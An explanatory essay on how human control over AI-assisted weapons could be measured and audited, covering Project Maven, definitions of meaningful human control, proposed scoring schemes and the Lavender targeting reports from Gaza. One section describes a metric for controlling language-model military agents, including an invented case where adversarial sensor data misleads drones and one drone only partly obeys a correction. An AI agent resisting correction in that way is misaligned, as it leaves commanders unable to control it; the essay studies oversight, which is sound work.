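# Measuring, documenting and auditing human control over weapons

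## What would it take to show that a person controlled an attack?

Human control over weapons means that a person, not a machine, decides when to use lethal force and against whom. Governments that bring artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces often promise to keep this control. The promise is hard to check because a person can approve an attack without examining it, and an outsider cannot easily tell a careless approval from a careful one. Researchers, soldiers and campaigners have therefore looked for evidence that distinguishes the two, such as how long the person took to decide, how often they refused, and what the computers stored.

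In a simple case from an American exercise in the summer of 2020, soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reviewed satellite images at a command post at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. A program had scanned the same images for targets. It marked a decommissioned tank and submitted the choice for their confirmation. After the soldiers confirmed it, the system sent a firing message to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher, and a rocket destroyed the tank. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), an extract from a Bloomberg feature, this was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

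An outsider watching from the edge of the range would have seen a rocket and a burning tank, but that wouldn't be enough to tell whether those soldiers controlled the shot. With access to the command post and its computers, the outsider could find better evidence.

| Step | Trace the step could leave | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The program scans the images | Image files, their dates, the software version | Whether the picture still matched the ground |
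| The program marks the tank | The marked object and its position | Why it marked this object, and what it missed |
| The soldiers confirm | Who confirmed, when the mark appeared, when the answer came | Whether anyone examined the picture |
| The message goes to the launcher | Sender, time, coordinates | Whether anyone could still have stopped the shot |
| The rocket lands | Wreckage, later images | Whether a wrong target would have met the same end |

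The published account does not mention what data the computers kept, so the middle column lists what such a system could store. The soldiers exercise their judgement at the confirmation, and even a complete log could record the second it happened without showing whether anyone compared the marked shape with the image. The soldiers may have studied it closely, but there was little to get wrong on a firing range, and a soldier who clicked without looking would have produced the same message and the same wreck.

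### Where people come into an attack

Firing comes near the end of a longer process. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps that the 18th Airborne Corps practised in its Scarlet Dragon exercises: find possible targets, identify them, locate them, filter them down to the lawful and valid ones, rank those, assign them to firing units, and fire. Analysts then assess the damage. The Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that American commands now use around the world, through these exercises. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the operator's screen shows a possible target inside a yellow box on live satellite or drone video. The operator selects the target, compares the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike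 and watches the result.

"The human" in this process is usually several people. One analyst validates the software's label, another person chooses the target, the chain of command approves the request, and a crew fires. Anyone claiming human control therefore has to specify who controlled which step. If the analyst merely accepted the label, that check gives no added assurance to a commander who relies on it.

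Armies want such software largely for its speed. Brigadier General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps told a conference that passing a target digitally to the shooter took 743 minutes in late 2020 and now took less than one, the defence news site C4ISRNet reported in August 2024. (His account includes an inflatable tank and a Marine launcher, so he may have been describing a different shot from the one on the summer evening.) Probasco adds that about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the Iraq war, and that army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

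CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or quality of judgement. It gives figures for speed, including more than 1,000 targets struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, but none for rigour. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, is more worried. In GZERO Media (2026), she describes a process so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding, although commanders still make the final call. Target counts cannot show whether CSIS or Manson is right about rigour.

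Maven is a decision-support system, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the approval to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one in the Pentagon debate can agree on what the term "autonomous weapon" covers. The difference between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons matters for evidence because the former leave an approval to examine for each attack, while with the latter the human decision comes earlier, in the choice of where, when and against what kind of object to activate the weapon.

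A person may also exercise control after an attack has begun, by deciding to stop it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot, because there may be too little time for approval. People set the rules of engagement, activate the system, watch it and can turn it off. An override is a human action that stops or changes something the machine is already doing. Supervision of this kind is harder to document than approval, which leaves a record of at least a click for every attack. When a supervisor lets an engagement run, the log shows no action by the supervisor, whether they agreed with it or were looking elsewhere.

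*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, notes that air defences at least work within narrow limits that somebody has set in advance. It also argues that states can ban or restrict a physical weapon but will find it much harder to regulate a judgement embedded in a process. That is a reason to treat decision-support systems as part of the problem, even though a person approves every strike.

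### The origin of "meaningful human control"

Meaningful human control is the standard that a person must have real, informed and effective control over the use of force, not just a formal role. The phrase comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal controls over weapons. Article 36 published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London, according to the organisation's press notice, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

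The paper responded to a British promise made in March 2013, when a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 compared this with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and judged that this could be entirely legal. The two statements are consistent only if "human control" requires very little. Article 36 pointed out that nobody imagines a weapon for which no human sets any parameters, so setting parameters cannot be enough. Two months later another minister gave the Commons almost exactly that assurance. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), he said that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in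 setting the parameters.

Article 36 asked instead for adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and people who answer for the outcome. It also asked for control over individual attacks. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed in 2014 that others were repeating the phrase without "over individual attacks", so it was unclear whether they meant control over a weapon system, over some of its functions, or over each attack. The omission changes what would count as proof, because a good test report is evidence about a weapon system and may have no bearing on what an operator did in a particular attack.

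A ministry can prove "human control" by showing that a person was involved, but that is not enough to prove "meaningful" human control. Article 36 (2015) wrote in a briefing for members of parliament that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs it. Horowitz and Scharre imagine someone in a room who presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, firing a weapon with each press. A human has fired the weapon, yet they call the control far from meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing written with Richard Moyes of Article 36, Roff rules out pressing "fire" without "cognitive clarity or awareness". All of these formulas depend on what is in the person's mind, which a camera in the room would not record. The American standard, from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, has a similar difficulty.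 The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, gives it as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An auditor would still have to find out whether the person exercised any judgement before assessing whether the level was appropriate.

### Authority, means and exercise

The sentence "a person controlled this attack" bundles together claims that need different proof. It helps to ask separately about authority, means and exercise.

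Authority is the formal power to approve, refuse or stop an attack. Orders, rules of engagement and software permissions can establish it, and it is the easiest thing to prove. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Taken literally, his statement is about authority, and it would also be true of the person with the light bulb.

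The means a person needs to judge are enough time, enough up-to-date information, and a way to refuse that works in practice. An investigator can establish much of this from the situation, including how old the image was, how many minutes passed between the mark and the shot, whether the screen offered a way to decline, and what happened to people who used it.

Exercise is the use of those means. It requires that the person looked at the evidence, considered whether the attack was right, and would have refused a bad one. Control is nominal when a person has the authority to approve or stop an attack but does not examine it or affect its outcome. A lack of authority or means can defeat a claim of control, since nobody can weigh a target without time or a picture of it. Having both shows only that control was possible. In the Fort Liberty shot, the soldiers apparently had the authority and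 probably had the means, but may or may not have used them.

Evidence on these points can come from before, during or after an attack. Tests and training beforehand can show that operators are able to catch mistakes. Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven noticed the algorithm's performance drop as the weather changed, and went to the developers to improve it. This is modest evidence that these users were checking the software's output, but it does not show that they did so in any later attack. The engagement record stores data from the attack itself: sensor data, what the display showed, and what orders were given, by whom and when. However, the armed force that made the attack normally holds this record. Afterwards, reviewers and investigators can question the people involved and compare their answers with the data. But outside scrutiny tends to follow attacks that go visibly wrong,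 as it did after the school strike at Minab in Iran (Livingstone 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). If an operator approves an attack without checking it and it happens to hit a lawful target, the failure to check may never be discovered.

None of this evidence measures a person's judgement directly, so assessors have to infer control from indicators, which are observable facts, such as review time, that serve as evidence about its quality. Two common indicators are decision time, the time between a target's appearance before a person and that person's decision, and the rejection rate, the share of a system's recommendations that the person declines. The same value of either indicator can reflect good or poor control. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and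 computers for information about it. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot understands the weapon and the situation and makes a judgement. The same few seconds spent deciding whether to strike a house in a city might be neglect. A low rejection rate could result from excellent software or from a reviewer who has stopped reading the recommendations.

An indicator's weight is the ratio of the chance of seeing it if the person examined the attack to the chance of seeing it if the person did not. A logged approval has a ratio close to one, because reviewers log approvals whether or not they examine the attack, so it is almost no evidence that the person exercised control. In a seeded test, an examiner places a case with a known right answer among the ordinary ones to see whether the reviewer catches it. Passing this test is stronger evidence, because a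 reviewer who is not looking will rarely catch a planted error.

### Who wants the evidence

The required strength of the inference depends on who is asking. Commanders want to know, preferably in advance, whether their own staff would stop a bad recommendation. The article on The Cove addresses their situation when it describes a window for authorisation measured in seconds. Commanders can run tests and read the logs, and a pattern of weak reviews is enough for them to act.

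Legislators need to know whether a promise of human control holds across a whole force. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Parliaments do not always get the information they need to judge such a warning. Article 36 noted that in 2013 the British government kept both its legal reviews of new weapons and its rules of engagement from the public, and would not commit to telling parliament before deploying an autonomous weapon.

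A court examines one attack and the particular people involved. Much of the early interest in meaningful human control came from fear of an "accountability gap", in which a machine strikes the wrong target and no human answers for it. Evidence about the means of control a person had can shift blame to someone else as well as assign it. For example, proof that an operator had four seconds to decide and an old image to go on may help the operator and count against whoever set that pace.

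Victims and their families want to know why the attack happened and whether anyone checked the target first, but they have the least access to the answer. Monitors of civilian harm often have to start from its effects. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. This finding tests a claim about results but does not establish whether the people who approved those strikes had examined them.

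Other states want verification, in which an outside party checks that a state is keeping its commitments. They have not yet agreed on what those commitments should be. The talks in Geneva will run for two more years, and the legal form of any rules is undecided. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in individual attacks. To find out, a foreign inspector would need targeting data, operator logs and perhaps the software, all of which an armed force has reason to keep from a possible enemy.

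## Which criteria have been proposed?

Even an inspector with access to the targeting data, logs and software would need to know what to look for and how much of it would be enough. Since 2013, campaigners, lawyers, philosophers and engineers have drawn up lists of criteria for meaningful human control. The lists overlap a good deal, but some criteria are much easier to check than others, and few have a defined threshold for passing.

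The entry on information is the most detailed in Article 36's original list. As the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* describes it, operators and planners should have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why a particular object was suggested as a target. If the system stored its displays, an inspector could check whether the operator's screen showed that reason. It is harder to determine whether the information was "adequate", because the word doesn't specify an amount.

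### Elements and levels

Roff and Moyes expanded the list in their 2016 briefing. They ask for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the surroundings; timely human action and the potential to intervene in time; and accountability to a certain standard. All of this leaves some evidence, such as test reports that show how often a weapon failed and in what conditions, dated images that show what information the operator had, and orders that show who was answerable. Roff and Moyes also place control over individual attacks at the tactical level, so a general's order for a whole campaign does not prove control over any one strike.

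An inspector would have trouble applying the word "timely", which Roff and Moyes allow to mean anything from picoseconds to days. They also allow another system or process to intervene instead of a human, so an automatic cut-off could meet that part of the test with nobody watching. They concede that nobody has defined an "attack" in practical terms, such as how far apart the targets may be or how long the firing may last. One approval might cover a single vehicle or an afternoon of strikes along a valley, so counting approvals means little until the term is defined. Roff and Moyes say it may be difficult to specify in detail how much of each element is sufficient, and they call where to draw the line a political choice.

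Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, instead ranked systems by how person and program divide the work. In a slightly adapted version, his levels run as follows:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
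4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

This is the easiest criterion to check, since software permissions and a log of operating modes would usually show the level. The tank shot at Fort Liberty was at level 3, and many defences against incoming rockets work at level 4. But the levels describe only authority, so the Fort Liberty shot would have been at level 3 whether or not the soldier was careful.

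Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, turned these levels into rules. They require level 1 or 2 by default and accept less human control only where states have agreed on a specific exception. Each exception is an "if-then" rule that depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A purely defensive weapon that operates in orderly surroundings and strikes only objects might be allowed level 4. Level 3 might be acceptable against people, or targets with people inside, on the high seas or in a desert without civilians. They rule out level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the targeting decisions can be traced to a person. Under their default, software that submits one target for approval, as at Fort Liberty, would need an agreed exception.

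Their model comes closest to a pass mark that a treaty could use, although states could still argue about a weapon's level. Amoroso and Tamburrini count a salvo fired at a particular line of tanks as level 1, even though each missile picks its own tank, because the person firing it has defined the mission so precisely. A ministry could also claim level 1 for a much more loosely defined mission. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, also reject a yes-or-no standard and let control vary with the setting and the competence of the people and machines available. An inspector applying a standard that varies with the setting would have to reconstruct the setting of every attack, including whether civilians were there.

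The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), working with the International Committee of the Red Cross, starts from three kinds of measures that an armed force can take. The force can restrict the weapon, for example by limiting its targets or how long it runs. It can control the surroundings by keeping civilians out of the area. It can also keep people in contact with the weapon while it operates, so that they can supervise it and step in. How much supervision an attack needs depends partly on how tight the other restrictions are. Weapon settings and cordons leave documents behind, which helps inspectors.

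### Awareness and responsibility

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) identified five core elements in official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021: awareness, weaponeering (choosing and setting up a weapon for a target), context control (limiting the conditions in which it operates), prediction and accountability. They follow the order of the targeting process. Commanders use what they know about the weapon and the surroundings to choose a weapon and set limits on it, then use that knowledge and those limits to predict the result. An inspector can follow the same sequence. If a commander didn't know that a building was in use as a school, a prediction that an attack would not harm civilians is unreliable, even if the weapon performed well in tests.

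Kwik lists several ways awareness can fail. The person may not understand the system, may trust it too much (automation bias), or may lack knowledge of the surroundings. Each failure requires different evidence. A training certificate can help show that an analyst understands the software, but a well-trained analyst can still trust it too much on a busy night. One of the journal's reviewers read Kwik's paper as treating predictability and accountability as goals of control rather than parts of it, although the published version lists both among its "facets". If accountability is a goal, finding someone to punish after a bad strike does not show that anyone controlled the strike.

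Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed a more general list, for AI systems of any kind. It builds on the philosophical idea that a system under meaningful human control responds to the relevant people's reasons, and that someone can trace responsibility for what it does to at least one human. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, summarise the resulting four properties:

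- The system has a clearly defined domain of use, with moral as well as technical limits, and mechanisms keep it there.
- People and automation have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
- People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
- Each action links to at least one person who is aware of being responsible for it.

Ability is the most useful addition for an inspector, because a trial can test it separately from authority.

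The table pairs the criteria with the evidence an inspector could request. The right-hand column lists the decisions still needed before anyone could pass or fail.

| Criterion | Evidence to request | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable technology (Roff and Moyes) | Test results, test conditions, fault reports | The tolerable error rate |
| Accurate information (Roff and Moyes) | Stored screens, image dates, intelligence reports | How much, and how recent |
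| Timely intervention (Roff and Moyes) | Time stamps, trials of the stop control | How many seconds, and whether a machine may intervene |
| Level of control (Sharkey; Amoroso and Tamburrini) | Software permissions, mode logs, mission orders | Which exceptions states accept |
| Limits on use (SIPRI; Kwik) | Target settings, boundaries, timers, position logs | The largest area and longest running time |
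| Awareness (Kwik) | Training records, questions put to operators | What this person had to know |
| Compatible pictures (Cavalcante Siebert) | Operators' answers set beside the system's data | How large a mismatch matters |
| Ability to control (Cavalcante Siebert) | Trials with planted faults | The required success rate |
| Responsible person (Roff and Moyes; Cavalcante Siebert) | Named commanders, interviews, disciplinary files | Whether that person could have acted differently |

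### Control as the lowest of six numbers

A commander can't work through such a table in the middle of a mission. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a number that a screen could show continuously. It is meant for military AI agents built on language models. These agents interpret orders in ordinary language, make their own plans and use software tools. Sahoo wants to measure how good human control of such a system is at a given moment, instead of asking whether the system is under meaningful human control.

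The answer is the Control Quality Score. It combines six metrics, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means full control.

| Metric | Calculation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | One minus the average gap between what operators meant by their instructions and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction | The change in behaviour after a correction divided by the change intended, relative to a target and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
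| Agreement | One minus the largest gap between agent's and operator's confidence in any key assessment, relative to a maximum | 0.6 |
| Reversibility | The unspent share of a budget for actions that no one can undo | 0.3 |
| Freshness | One minus the time since the last confirmed update between agent and operator, relative to a maximum | 0.5 |
| Swarm coherence | The share of agents that responded correctly to the latest test command and are acting as ordered | 0.7 |

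The score is the lowest of the six metrics, so a high value on one can't make up for a low value on another. Above 0.8 the mission continues as normal. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander checks the agents more often, and below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 every action needs explicit authorisation, and below 0.2 the agents go into a safe state, for example by returning to base. Sahoo also sets minimums for certification before deployment. For example, a large correction such as an order to abort must produce at least 90% of the intended change.

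Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target. Three drones treat the data as genuine, and the score falls from its initial 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to disregard the target, but one drone redirects only 40% of its sensor time. The score drops to 0.58 and the restrictions begin. Resetting that drone's belief state brings the score back to 0.71, and it reaches 0.86 after a scheduled update.

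Some of the arithmetic needs more work. The score of 0.58 came from agreement alone and would have been the same if every drone had obeyed perfectly, although Sahoo says it captured the combined effect of the failures in agreement and correction. The reversibility metric falls below 0.6 once the agents have used just over 40% of their budget, which freezes the rest of the budget long before the metric reaches its alert threshold of 0.3. Sahoo acknowledges that the metrics still need empirical calibration and that an enemy could deliberately lower the score to make the agents stop working.

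The agreement metric has a more basic problem. It compares the agent's confidence with the operator's, so an operator who copies whatever the agent believes gets a perfect value, even though this is how a person with only nominal control behaves. The other metrics mostly track whether the machine obeys and keeps its operator informed. That matters a great deal with agents of this kind, but it doesn't show that anyone examined a target.

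### Control as a weighted sum

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, add their numbers up instead. They score weapons that attack computer systems and choose their own targets and actions without a person approving each one. A weapon gets between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions, with these weights:

- Understanding (0.25): how well the state has studied the weapon's behaviour.
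- Prediction (0.25): whether it can list the targets in advance.
- Override (0.30): whether a designated operator can abort at any moment.
- Time (0.10): how long an action is visible before it becomes irreversible.
- Audit (0.10): whether logs survive and an outside body can review them.

Override has the largest weight because European AI law and Red Cross guidance both stress the ability to stop a system. Nayak and colleagues found no published expert survey that would supply the numbers, and they call the weights illustrative.

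Suppose a weapon scores 0.9 on everything except time, where it scores zero because each action is already irreversible when anyone can first see it. The weighted sum is 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.81. The highest score Nayak and colleagues give any of the eleven real cyber operations they assess is 0.66, for Volt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. A weapon that nobody has time to stop would therefore score higher than all eleven. It would score zero under Sahoo's rule of taking the lowest value.

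They do set a minimum for the total, and it depends on the target. They define a borderline system whose override score is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, and whose other scores all equal *π*, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. The borderline system's weighted sum is the pass mark:

pass mark = 0.70 × *π* + 0.30 × (1 − 1/*R*)

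If *R* is 15, a value that no court has adopted, the pass mark is 0.875 when *π* is 0.85, and it rises to 0.98 when the targets are wholly civilian. The weapon that scored 0.81 fails. If its four good scores rose from 0.9 to 1.0, its total would be 0.90 and it would pass the 0.875 mark, even though nobody would have time to intervene. Nayak and colleagues notice the same problem with override, so they require a second check, in which each dimension must match the borderline system's score. When *π* is 0.85, the required scores are about 0.93 for override and 0.85 for every other dimension.

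| System | Weighted sum | At least 0.875? | Every floor met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on four dimensions, 0 on time | 0.81 | No | No |
| 1.0 on four dimensions, 0 on time | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| 1.0 on four dimensions, 0.60 on override | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Well-governed defensive system imagined by Nayak and colleagues | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |

Their draft treaty language omits the floors. It lets a state escape responsibility for harm if the weapon's total score exceeded the pass mark at deployment and the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. A weapon could meet the first condition even if it fell below the floor for time or override. If a treaty ever used such a score, this omission would matter more than the exact weights.

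Nayak and colleagues also tested whether other raters would reach the same scores, using three separate runs of a language model that worked from the scoring rules and a one-line summary of each case. The three runs produced similar scores. All of them put every real operation lower than Nayak and colleagues had, with a maximum of 0.37. The imagined defensive system, the one example of compliance, scored 0.80 to 0.82 and so fell below the pass mark. Three runs of a language model are a poor substitute for a panel of experts, as Nayak and colleagues admit, and may share the same errors. Still, the result shows how easily a system just above a pass mark can fall below it when someone else does the scoring.

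The authors give the lower score when public reports do not cover a dimension. This makes it easier to reach their finding that no real operation comes near the pass mark, although they say it counts against that finding. The rule has some appeal for inspections because a state would have to disclose evidence to earn a better score, but a low score could then mean either poor control or secrecy.

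A separate minimum for each measure, or floor, suits an inspector better than a summed score. In a sum, good logs can partly make up for having no time to stop an attack, which makes no sense to the people being attacked. Floors also don't need a common scale, so one can be in seconds, another in metres and another in the share of planted errors caught. Sahoo's rule of taking the lowest value also avoids trade-offs, but it treats 0.6 for freshness as equivalent to 0.6 for interpretation, and nobody has shown that the two are. However, someone must justify every floor, and one faulty measurement can fail a sound system. Any formula is useful only if its inputs measure control, and very few experiments have examined whether they do.

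### An experiment with drivers

George and colleagues ran one such experiment with 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from a Dutch university, in a car simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that pushed back. The drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-way road with the speed fixed, so they controlled only the steering. The researchers had told them that the automation might make dangerous mistakes. In each automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

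Each driver did one run by hand and eight with automation. In four of the automated runs, driver and automation pushed on the wheel together ("haptic shared control"). In the other four, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over ("traded control"). After every run, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10 about, for example, whether they had felt sufficient control, whether the car had understood their intentions and whether they had felt responsible. Most of the statements came from Cavalcante Siebert's properties. The researchers compared the ratings with the drivers' behaviour, including reaction time, steering force, number of takeovers and how close the car came to a collision.

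The researchers had predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly reported more control. The researchers suggest that a late correction has to be larger and may therefore feel more like control. The other 13 predicted links did not appear, including the one between the number of takeovers and feeling responsible. With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed real but weak effects. The steering-conflict result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for 15 tests, but the reaction-time result would not. It is therefore safer to conclude that fast reactions failed to predict a sense of control than that slow ones produce it.

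Drivers reacted sooner, took over more often and kept a longer margin before collision under shared control, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also felt more in control. However, their ratings did not reliably reflect what the automation was doing. It followed a recorded path and could not adapt to anyone, so drivers who felt that the car understood them were responding to how the steering wheel felt. Drivers also felt responsible under both methods, and George and colleagues think that telling them beforehand that they were responsible was enough to make them feel this way. Awareness of responsibility counts towards meaningful control on Cavalcante Siebert's list, but an operator could have it without any realistic chance of preventing a mistake.

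Few of the numerical results from the driving simulator carry over to weapons. A driver steers continuously, sees the road and learns within seconds whether a correction worked, while an analyst approving targets makes separate decisions from images and may never learn what was in a targeted building. The simulator produced a dangerous fault in every automated run, which kept the drivers alert, whereas someone reviewing good targeting software might go days without seeing an error. The drivers also faced no enemy trying to deceive them. The comparison is somewhat closer for defences with a human supervisor, since both jobs involve stopping a machine that is already acting.

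The method applies better to weapons. An army could run seeded tests on a targeting screen, record what analysts do and ask them afterwards how much control they felt. If their answers were as weakly related to their behaviour as the drivers' ratings were, an investigator should give little weight to an operator's claim to have been in control.

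## Do decision times and rejection rates show scrutiny?

Because an operator's sense of control is unreliable, investigators can use computer logs instead. If a targeting program records when each recommendation appeared, and how and when the operator responded, an investigator can calculate decision times and rejection rates, though interpreting them is harder.

"Decision time" can mean the time available, the time taken or the time spent on the evidence. Suppose an analyst has ten minutes before a target moves out of reach, and approves the target after spending three minutes on an unrelated phone call and one on the evidence. An ordinary log would show only that the decision took four minutes. A more detailed log would also list the images and reports the analyst opened, though people can open a report without reading it.

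If an analyst had little time to decide, whoever set the pace may be to blame. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised this problem at the September 2026 hearing in Washington. Oliverio reports that Mysyshyn gave Ukraine as an example of AI compressing decisions from hours to minutes. If the analyst had plenty of time but used little of it, the explanation must lie with the analyst or the rules they worked under.

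### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known decision time in AI targeting is 20 seconds. It comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him how the army chose people to bomb in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The program had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. Officers set a threshold, and anyone rated above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people. Other software tracked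 them and alerted an officer when one came home. The air force usually bombed them there at night, with their families around them.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had marked about 90% of them correctly. The army then approved its general use. From then on, the officers said, nobody had to ask why Lavender had marked a junior suspect or look at the raw intelligence. They only had to check that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings and a woman on the list meant a mistake.

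A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". Twenty seconds is enough to tell a man's voice from a woman's, and if the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to a check of the expected civilian deaths. Two of the officers said the army had fixed the permitted number in advance, at up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect, so this check did not weigh each case on its merits.

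Twenty seconds was enough for B. to judge from a voice whether a target was male, and he may have been right every time. But the check could not detect that a man was a civilian. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and all of them would have passed even if B. had listened for five minutes.

Lack of time does not seem to explain the 20 seconds either. Checking sixty targets at that rate takes 20 minutes, a small part of a working day. B. presumably had other duties, and he said the short check saved a lot of time, but his account suggests that he spent 20 seconds on each target because of a rule.

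Some officers defended the rule. One argued that a junior militant did not justify the staff time and that in war you accept the machine's margin of error, including the civilian deaths it causes. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. On this view, the army had already checked the sample, so checking each person again would add little.

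That argument holds only if the sample was representative of the list the army went on to use, which is doubtful for several reasons. B. said that they lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that when the definition of a Hamas operative was broad, the machine included police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% result cannot be assumed to hold at a lower threshold. The sample, as Abraham describes it, also tested affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so some of the "correct" 90% may have been civilians. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the staff checked 300 people, it would leave the true figure between about 87% and 93%. Even if 90% held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake.

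### The denial and the later evidence

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a response to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. It said its procedures also required an assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

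Much of this describes what the rules required, while the officers described what they did. The two accounts still conflict, because the officers said that the army had authorised the shortcut. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture that supports the officers on one point. In it, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, explained how a program found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and how his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the denial that the IDF tries to predict who is a terrorist, although the lecturer also stressed that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not, however, appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers.

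Later disclosures have added detail but have not settled the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, an analyst could read everything on the screen and still approve the wrong person. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous interviewees from the Israeli forces. One of them puts Lavender's margin of error at 15% and says it linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*. Those figures would mean roughly 9,000 to 10,500 phone numbers were wrongly linked to Hamas members, though one person may have several numbers.

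The Times of Israel criticises the film for leaving out dates, places and the speakers' roles, and for subtitles that make some statements firmer than they were in Hebrew. Abraham was responsible for both the article and the film, and viewers cannot tell whether any of the six officers from 2024 are among the film's 24 witnesses. The film is therefore weaker confirmation than the number of witnesses suggests.

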